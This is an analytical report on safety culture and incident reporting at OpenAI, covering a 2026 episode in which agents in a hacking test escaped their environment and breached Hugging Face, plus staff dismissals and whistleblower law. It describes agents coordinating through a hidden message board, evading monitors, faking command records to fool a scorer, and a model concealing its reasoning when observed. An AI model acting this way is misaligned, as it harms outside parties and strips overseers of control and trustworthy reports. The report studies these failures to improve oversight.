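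This sounds like a place where a junior employee can easily propose something, but it is less clear that she can easily object. French-Owen doesn't directly describe how colleagues criticise each other's work, and in the disagreements about code that he describes, the team that plans to do the work usually decides. An engineer who dislikes a design can build a better one for comparison, but a tester who thinks a model should not be released has no rival product to show. In such a company, the tester would probably do best to build a test that makes the problem visible, something the GPT-4o testers lacked.

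His remarks about Slack may also help explain how a warning could fail to reach the right people. Nearly all communication went through Slack, and he found it "incredibly distracting" for anyone who didn't carefully choose which channels to follow. A decision-maker could easily have missed a channel about sycophancy.

French-Owen left on good terms and might want to return, so he had little reason to dwell on unpleasant exchanges. He also warns that teams differ greatly and that he saw only a small part of the company. But former colleagues also describe open disagreement. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about a dispute that began in 2020 over Replika, an app that let people create AI companions using OpenAI's technology. She and others thought this was risky for vulnerable users, while some colleagues said adults should be free to do as they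 liked. The two sides argued in memos and on Slack, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

These are a few people's recollections of one company, and none of those people measured how often colleagues criticise each other's work or what happens to those who do. The recollections are also no basis for comparing the company with Anthropic or Google, where manners may be quite different. Researchers could run a simple survey asking staff at several companies whether they had doubted a colleague's safety result in the past year, whether they had told that colleague, and whether the result changed.

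## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: early signs seen inside OpenAI and not acted on

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen signs of such behaviour more than six weeks earlier. Some of the people responsible for handling incidents did not know what these colleagues had seen, whereas the people who decided on the GPT-4o launch in 2025 knew that some testers were uneasy.

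### What staff saw between May and July

Most public information about what the staff did comes from two documents OpenAI published on August 26. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) using an unauthorised message board. The team also noticed agents going online against the rules. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had started leaving one another notes in a shared store of software packages.

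On June 27 a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious traffic inside its research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and linked it to agents that were using the package store to leave each other messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

The package store crashed late on July 4 under the agents' traffic. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and launched a rebuilt version. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. Agents were online again on July 8 and began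 breaking into Hugging Face on July 11.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. On July 19 an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI's responders to stop the hacking tests, and on July 20 they found evidence that OpenAI's own models had carried out the break-in. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the hack.

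OpenAI describes the missed signs slightly differently in its two documents. The technical report says that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response. The accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have", which admits fault in a way that "could have" does not. It also acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

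### Two employees' e-mails to executives

Neither document mentions an earlier warning. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes e-mails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

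The newspaper saw the messages, so its account of the exchange does not depend on memory alone. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. According to the same report, outside security researchers told OpenAI about bugs, including one that exposed staff communications, and said the company disregarded them at first.

The two employees were right about the monitoring. OpenAI later found that its chain-of-thought monitors, programs that check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, were not running on these tests. It says the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors available in spring would probably have done less well, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make the later ones better at spotting this kind of behaviour.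 The earlier monitors might have taken longer to raise an alert, or missed the behaviour.

In *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) report that OpenAI publicly blames insufficient security controls and models that improved faster than it expected. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told them that there were also "things internally that we can change and improve". This explanation has less to do with deadlines than the employees' account does, but the two are compatible, since a company that underestimates its models will see little reason to slow down for them.

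After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. WIRED reported that the incident also prompted the company to re-evaluate its safety culture.

### Where each warning stopped

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* sums up the technical report by saying that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Missing a sign and failing to act on it are different faults with different remedies, so it helps to consider each sign separately.

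| Sign | What people did | Where it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor monitoring of tests, months earlier | Two employees e-mailed executives, who wanted the tests to go quickly | Escalated and not acted on |
| Message board and internet access, late May | A team observed them | Apparently not escalated far enough |
| Network alert, June 27 | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue | Danger not recognised |
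| Takeover of the package store, July 5–6 | Responders repaired the store, and testing resumed | Recognised as a security fault, but not as a problem with the models |
| Unusual account activity, July 19 | Responders stopped the tests | Acted on, eight days after the break-in began |

OpenAI has not said why the late May observation went no further. The team may have been afraid to make a fuss, or it may have told a manager who dropped the matter. Most plausibly, it thought that nothing much was wrong. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that affects every current frontier model, and people who see agents cheat every week may stop finding it remarkable, as NASA's managers did with foam. The behaviour was also already known in the industry. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their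 users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI was one of four companies that had supplied models and information for the report.

More lenience would have helped the team only if its members were afraid to speak up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated January 12, said that staff should feel "safe and supported in speaking up", especially when unsure. Staff may not have believed this. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that three employees fired in October allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, which the company denies. But nobody has reported that the May team kept quiet out of fear.

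On June 27 the on-call staff who responded knew roughly what was happening and judged it acceptable, perhaps because they expected a hacking test to produce hacking. A blunter colleague could have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated could talk to one another, but only if she knew about the isolation requirement. The on-call staff may also have been reluctant to interrupt another team's work, which would be conflict avoidance. OpenAI's account gives no evidence either way, and it says only that they "advised", so someone else may have made the decision.

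The failure on July 5 and 6 had more to do with information not being passed on than with how people treated each other. One group at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, and another had linked it to the alert in June, yet the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. (OpenAI may have described the June alert with some hindsight, in which case the responders knew less.) The 1974 Dulles warning failed to reach TWA in much the same way. Even if people had been frank and friendly in May, the July responders would still have needed to know that someone was investigating a related problem. A log of odd behaviour that every responder had to search before restarting a test would have helped more than a friendlier culture.

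The two employees who e-mailed executives were brave enough and clear enough. If the newspaper's account is right, the executives understood the request and put the schedule first. A more forceful e-mail might have changed their minds, but a rule that no test of a capable model could start without monitoring would have been more reliable, because nobody would have had to win the argument a few weeks before a release.

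### What outside investigators did not examine

Independent researchers investigated the incident, but they studied the agents rather than the people involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days' work at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI did not pay them, and it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

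The researchers had agreed with OpenAI to study seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the incident, and what it planned to change. OpenAI also set the period to be studied, June 26 to July 13, which excludes the late May observation, and nearly all the data the researchers reviewed was from July 7 or later. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth about the agents' behaviour and the data. They did not see OpenAI's report before its publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task.

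The account of what staff knew therefore comes from their employer. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's outside lawyers. METR had earlier proposed giving independent investigators of serious AI incidents several kinds of access, including interviews with staff. Those investigations were mainly meant to find out why models misbehave, so even they might not have covered why a responder let a test continue.

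Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI closely, complains in the commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn from the incident. The Columbia board published Rodney Rocha's unsent e-mail and his reason for not sending it, but nobody has published what OpenAI's on-call staff thought on June 27. OpenAI could publish this without naming them, and would probably get more honest answers if it also promised not to punish them.

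### When responders have to stop a test

In August OpenAI announced changes to how it handles such signs, some in force and others being prepared. One is a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, with a set response for each level of severity. Both examples would have covered what the team saw in late May, so team members would not have had to decide for themselves whether it was worth mentioning. The company also plans to specify which teams must respond and who may decide to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

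Under another rule, the most serious alerts from the chain-of-thought monitors page staff at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The value of this rule is easiest to see by comparing the company's interests with those of the person on call. If an unnecessary pause costs *C*, letting a real escape continue costs *L*, and the chance that the alert is real is *p*, the company should want a pause whenever

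*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose a pause costs $20,000 and a real escape costs $10 million. The company should then want a pause whenever the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. But the engineer on call faces different consequences. If she stops a colleague's test over a false alarm, she will certainly have to explain herself in the morning, whereas if she lets a real escape continue, she will share the blame with many others. If having to explain herself is even a tenth as bad for her as sharing that blame, she will stop the test only when she thinks the chance of a real escape is above 10%. She would therefore let the test continue after an alert with a 5% chance of being real, which is far too risky for the company.

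Under the new rule, she doesn't have to be brave or blunt to pause the test, because the company expects her to do it and her colleague has no reason to resent it. The rule also reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced, because OpenAI's responders must show that an alert is false before they let a test continue.

The rule is less certain to have stopped the test on June 27. The alert that day was real, so the rule, taken literally, would have required the responders to pause. But they had an innocent-sounding explanation, and someone in a hurry might treat "it's only the hacking test" as proof that an alert is false. The alert also came from a network security tool, while OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule in connection with the monitors that read models' reasoning.

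A pause also achieves little if people restart the work before they understand what went wrong. The July outage in effect paused OpenAI's hacking tests, but they resumed on July 7 with the known holes closed and the message board still unexplained. The rule on who may approve a restart could therefore matter as much as the rule on stopping, particularly if that person is not responsible for the release date.

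### Machine monitors and human reports

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools in training or testing. A monitor has advantages over an employee as a source of reports, because it runs at night and its reports aren't withheld to protect a career or softened to spare a colleague. In the formula at the beginning of this report, monitoring can raise both the chance that someone notices an event and the chance that a report goes out.

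Automated systems raised the alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, but people acted fully only on the last. A monitor can page a responder, but the responder may still decide that the matter can wait. The two employees were worried that some tests had too little monitoring. A program that watches agents would not have recorded that problem, and people are better placed to notice it.

Monitors may also be getting less reliable as models change. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, launched on September 3, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to Fortune (2026). In a letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quotes the company as calling the model "less monitorable" and adds that the model showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being observed. The senator wants compulsory independent audits and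 has an interest in stressing the danger, but OpenAI itself found the decline.

Records of what agents do can also be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they studied, in which agents had faked part of the record of their commands or the results. They saw only small trials of the technique, meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, while Wijk and colleagues say the transcripts they received contained outputs that agents had altered. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, a company that relies on monitors still needs employees who will say when a log looks wrong.

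### The September disclosure process

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, sets out a process for telling the public about models that act against their developers' intentions. According to Fried and Sabin, any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and assign to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a report within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice first. Legal and security obligations can also delay the details.

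An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. This gives her a recognised way to disagree, so she need not choose between silence and a leak. However, the two employees who warned about monitoring had also taken their concerns to executives, who turned them down. An appeal helps most if the person who hears it has less to lose from disclosure than the person who overruled her. OpenAI could send appeals to the safety committee of its foundation's board, which already oversees the company's safety practices.

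The process is too slow to stop an agent that has just escaped. If someone had flagged the renewed internet access on July 8, six business days would have ended on July 16, the day Hugging Face itself announced the break-in. The process could have made more difference in May. Twelve business days from May 26 would have ended on June 11, a month before the break-in, and whoever had to explain the message board publicly would presumably have asked what the board was for.

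OpenAI published six reports along with the framework. In one case, models tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data. In another, they uploaded files to public websites without asking. A third report described agents using the package store as a message board during training. The earliest incident took place the previous October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. The company says it will lean towards publishing even when it is unsure whether an incident matters, which is sensible given how little the message board seemed to matter at first.

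The main weakness is that the process is voluntary. Unlike American pilots or Danish air traffic controllers, an OpenAI employee who flags an incident depends on a promise the company can change. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed in the United States by early September would not have covered these events. He wanted lawmakers to extend those laws.

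### Tens of thousands of episodes

Ten days after OpenAI published its six reports, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Some involved escapes from test environments, attempts to avoid monitors, or message boards. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who also said that some of the attempts had failed, some testers had been trying to make models misbehave, and most episodes had caused no known harm in the real world. The total is not a count of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the most severe the company had seen.

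Such totals are possible even if models rarely misbehave, because companies run so many tests. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could solve only by escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

Hospitals and airlines have usually struggled to get people to report incidents. AI companies now record many episodes automatically, whether or not anyone reports them, and the harder task is finding the few that matter. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 episodes would take 5,000 hours, or about three months for ten people. A large AI company can afford that, and NASA's staff get through a similar number of aviation reports in about three months. But many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case would be harder to review than a pilot's report, which is written to be read, because they ran to millions of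 tokens, the word fragments that models work with.

Wijk and colleagues had this difficulty even with a single incident. They had about 1,300 transcripts and had to let AI agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that took the researchers some time to catch, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Altman said OpenAI's own review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

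False alarms make sorting alerts harder still. A hypothetical monitor checks 100,000 runs, ten of which are serious. If it catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other runs, it will produce about 500 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 50 will be real. Responders who spend half an hour on each alert will spend about 250 hours on false alarms, and after the first hundred they will probably judge alerts false very quickly. People who have stopped expecting danger can dismiss a real alert this way in a gentle workplace or a harsh one.

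A gentle culture still helps with some of this work, because someone sorting episodes will wrongly dismiss a few, and she is more likely to go back and correct herself if her manager is lenient about honest mistakes. But the sorting depends more on high standards and a clear decision about what counts as serious. That decision is hardest for hacking tests, in which agents are likely to try forbidden things all the time. Applying OpenAI's rule about boundary-breaking to every such attempt would give responders more alerts than they could handle, but exempting hacking tests would exempt ExploitGym, the test in which the models got out.

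## Dismissals and silence agreements at OpenAI, and what protects staff who speak

An employee who notices an incident has to consider what she could lose by reporting it. In early 2024, OpenAI's exit papers asked departing employees never to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign or later spoke out risked losing stock they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice facing Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, who could either sign or risk nearly $2 million to stay free to warn the public. He didn't sign. After press coverage that May, OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their equity and released most of them from the promise.

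The agreements bound people who had left, so they did not stop anyone from filing a report at work. But they also forbade former staff to mention that the agreements existed. An outsider who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they had any.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, and to let staff criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and for companies not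 to retaliate against anyone who went public after these channels failed. Two years later, OpenAI dismissed three people in a dispute over contacts with independent organisations of this kind.

### The three dismissals of autumn 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All three worked on safety, and they had regularly posted about it online in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

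A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They argue that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need outside experts to help deal with them. They say they followed the working norms of the time, and that if OpenAI now dismisses people for what was normal a month earlier, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They worry that former colleagues have become afraid to speak, and they ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

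OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company denied the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust". OpenAI did not say publicly which policy each person had broken.

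Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on October 29 to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They requested answers by November 13. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had studied the Hugging Face incident. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

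OpenAI has some good reasons to say little. It can't easily describe a secret that someone allegedly shared without revealing part of it, and employers seldom publish evidence against named people. A company whose systems are dangerous in the wrong hands also has to control who learns how they work. But saying so little leaves the remaining staff with only a general accusation and three detailed denials.

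### Was the line known beforehand?

A just culture depends on people knowing in advance what the organisation will punish. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say its norms shifted. The researchers' accounts also differ from one another, so whether each of them knew what OpenAI would punish has to be considered separately.

| Researcher | That person's account | What would help to settle it |
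| --- | --- | --- |
| Korbak | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he did so | A written rule, in force at the time, on what he could tell METR and by what means |
| Balesni | He worked on an agreement between companies, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything | A rule limiting such contacts, and what his managers told him |
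| Wang | She had permission to use an executive's e-mail for recruiting, asked IT to end it, later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes | Records of her request, of what she opened and of what she reported |

The line is least clear in Korbak's case. The letter says that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time", which is hard to reconcile with a clear rule. But the company may mean an older, more general rule against sharing confidential information. Everyone could know that rule without knowing how it applied to an employee whose job was to share information with an outside investigator. Under Reason's decision tree, it matters whether a procedure was intelligible as well as whether it existed.

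If OpenAI had told staff to keep records of their contacts with outside researchers, turning on disappearing messages would have broken a known rule. Without such an instruction, using the setting is weak evidence of anything, because people who handle sensitive information often turn it on as a precaution. But the dispute is harder to resolve because neither side can now produce the deleted messages.

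Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch and two other supporters of whistleblowers, quotes this remark. Employees can't know in advance how much is "too much" unless someone tells them. But this is Balesni's account, and OpenAI may have had a more precise reason.

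The rule in Wang's case is hardly in doubt, since anyone would know without a policy that an executive's confidential mail is private. If her account is complete, she made a slip and reported it promptly, and a just culture would console her and fix the access settings. If the investigation found something more, a different response might be fair, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let an outsider decide.

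Just culture also depends on who decides and how. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, and say that nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. The company may not have relied on that rumour, but if it did, it should have heard their answer first.

Applying the substitution test would mean finding out what other safety researchers at OpenAI were doing that summer. If many of them talked informally with people at METR or Redwood Research, the three did what a typical colleague would have done, and quite a few people still at the company now have reason to worry about their own messages. OpenAI could reduce that worry by publishing the rules and promising not to punish earlier contacts that staff disclose by a certain date. The promise would have to exclude deliberate leaks, as aviation's reporting schemes exclude deliberate violations.

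### Fear among the remaining staff

Most of the evidence that colleagues have become afraid comes from the three researchers, who no longer work at OpenAI and are defending their own conduct. Nobody has published a count of concerns raised at OpenAI before and after October 1. But such fear does not depend on whether the dismissals were justified. After the Bawa-Garba case, an apparently mistaken belief made some British doctors wary of recording their errors.

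There is also evidence of open dissent. Korbak and colleagues write that before the dismissals people at OpenAI could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and they mention that 394 employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That is a lot of signatures for a contentious cause, but signing with hundreds of others is safer than reporting a specific incident alone, because an employer can't easily dismiss 394 people.

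None of the three says that OpenAI fired them for reporting an incident to a manager. An engineer who sees an agent leave its test environment could reasonably conclude that telling her manager is as safe as before but telling a friend at METR is less safe. That distinction will be harder to maintain if outside evaluators work inside the company. On September 12 Sam Altman called giving evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea, and on September 29 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The engineer would then need to know whether she may answer an evaluator's questions about an odd log file.

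Koch argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for sharing it. These actions can be consistent, since a company can welcome evaluators through a formal arrangement and still forbid private conversations with them. But an evaluator who gets only what the company has approved may miss what a worried employee would have mentioned informally. Even formal interviews with staff reveal little if they are worried about saying too much.

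### How far a friendly tone can offset the risk

A friendly manager can remove many of the small penalties for speaking up, such as a sarcastic reply or a reputation as a complainer. Many of the employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed had kept quiet to avoid penalties like these. A friendly manager can do less about the large penalties, because the manager usually doesn't control them.

Suppose an engineer has $2 million in equity, about what Kokotajlo risked, and thinks there is a 1% chance that raising a concern will cost her all of it. Her expected loss is $20,000. If she then sees colleagues dismissed for reasons she doesn't understand and raises her estimate to 5%, the expected loss becomes $100,000. Her manager may be as kind as before, but he can reassure her only about decisions he makes himself. Dismissals like those in October probably involve lawyers, security staff and executives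 she has never met.

People don't decide whether to speak by multiplying, and some will speak whatever the consequences, as Kokotajlo did. The calculation also leaves out the damage to her career if other companies hear that she is difficult. But it shows why one unexplained dismissal can affect the decision to speak more than a lot of everyday kindness does.

A friendly workplace may even make it harder to tell what is allowed. Colleagues who trust one another tend to learn what is acceptable by watching what others do, and seldom look up the written policy. This is pleasant and quick until the company enforces the policy. The letter describes people working in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways" with each other and with outsiders. Its writers plainly valued that, but they now ask for written procedures.

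Dismissals can also discourage reporting when the reason for them is unclear. Sayidali and colleagues give an earlier example from January 2026, when OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and most of her colleagues probably can't either, so an employee who is considering whether to object to the next launch has to guess whether objecting could get them fired.

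### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson had a different main complaint about OpenAI, its reliance on trial and error. He had worked there for three and a half years and says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany its major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays passages from the essay he published when he left that October. He argued that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He also wrote that he never met a colleague there with experience of making aircraft fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down.

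Robinson considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". They were short of time, and there is no sign in these passages that they were afraid. A more lenient manager would not have helped them much. They needed someone to move a deadline or pay experienced safety engineers to do the work that nobody had time for. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives had to come from outside the company.

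OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded by listing improvements to the company's test environment security, its monitoring and its work with outside evaluators. These improvements address Robinson's worry about growing failures better than his complaint about pace, although OpenAI's pauses in training presumably give some people time to think. Robinson had hired a public relations firm, and said the decision to speak was his alone. News reports did not connect his resignation to the three dismissals.

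If he had signed the exit agreement of early 2024, publishing that essay could have put his equity at risk, so ending those agreements seems to have made a practical difference. But someone who speaks out after leaving can no longer see what the next model does, and the company loses an employee who was willing to object.

### What surveys and interviews can show

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and that 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity.

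The survey comes from Movchan Agency, a communications firm, and Mousicos gives the percentages without a sample size or a method. Both matter a great deal here. Without them nobody can tell whether the respondents train frontier models or add chatbots to shopping websites. People who have something to complain about may also be keener to answer. If the true share were 60%, and people who had stayed silent were three times as likely to respond as the others, the survey would show

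(0.6 × 3) / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.82

which is the published figure. The question was also broader than the headline, since it covered concerns about a model's capability or accuracy as well as safety.

Even if the 82% figure is right, it doesn't show that staff at AI companies are unusually silent, because the share was about the same among the employees of ordinary businesses whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed. The comparison is rough, since the questions differed and both samples may be unrepresentative. If the AI workers' reasons for silence are typical, staff worry a lot about money and future jobs, and polite meetings don't address either concern.

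AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has designed a survey that tries to avoid some of these problems. It asks what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI recruits through channels meant to confirm where people work, includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and looks for inconsistent responses afterwards. These checks should keep out impostors, but they can't make contented employees take part, and a group known for helping whistleblowers may attract people who want to blow the whistle themselves.

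*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published in November, draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new models entirely. Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

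OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down even when this is costly. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The fears in this account are about the models and the executives' priorities, not about reprisals. The sources describe lively arguments inside both companies, so at least some people are voicing their doubts at work. Someone who argues openly and still thinks the executives don't understand has a problem with escalation, which more encouragement to speak would not solve. The sources spoke to the reporter anonymously, which suggests some caution about being identified but doesn't show what they feared. A reporter looking into unsafe models will also hear more from worried employees than from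 calm ones.

### What the companies promise

A written commitment can protect an employee from decisions that a friendly manager doesn't control. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for their written commitments on speaking up, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. Most other developers scored 10% or lower.

Anthropic's score is based on several commitments in the version of its policy that the researchers examined. Staff could anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, if they thought the company was breaking it, and the company would protect them from retaliation. Reports about that officer's own conduct could go to members of the board. Anthropic also promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could stop employees, former employees or job candidates from raising safety concerns publicly. That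 promise, which the researchers found nowhere else, rules out agreements like the ones OpenAI used until 2024.

G42 also promised anonymous reporting, and Microsoft promised protection from retaliation. xAI's commitment covered employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI lost marks because its framework included a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation. The researchers scored only the frameworks, so they may not have counted promises in separate documents, such as OpenAI's policy on raising concerns.

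Anthropic's channel is only for reporting breaches of the company's own policy. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test but everyone follows the policy, an engineer who thinks the policy itself is inadequate has no breach to report. Anthropic has also replaced the version of the policy that the researchers scored, and the new one dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. When a policy contains fewer commitments, a channel for reporting breaches covers less.

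Anonymity also has limits. If only four people saw the test, the officer may easily guess who sent the message. A promise not to retaliate is meant to protect the sender in that case, but unless a court can rule on it, the company itself judges whether it has kept the promise.

### What the law protects

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, on the law after the October dismissals. Bullock said that existing law generally protects whistleblowers in California who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Based on what was public at the time, the three researchers would probably not have qualified for protection, even if they had been raising an alarm.

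Bullock's view has a sensible basis, since otherwise an employee could hand trade secrets to any group that claimed an interest in safety. But METR may understand a strange transcript much better than a government office would. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a middle course, in which companies would agree on an independent organisation to receive such concerns.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection specific to AI. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report breaches of the law or a danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, defined as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send the reporter monthly updates, a form of the feedback that hospital staff valued.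 But a product engineer who comes across a danger by chance may not be covered.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly imposes duties on companies. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. This may help employees indirectly, because managers who are legally required to report incidents have a reason to want to hear about them. For protection against dismissal, employees would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues single out that law as an exception among state laws, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct.

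The federal proposals would go further than California's law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also bar contracts that force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. A draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. As of late August 2026, all three were still proposals.

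The table compares what an employee could report under the main protections.

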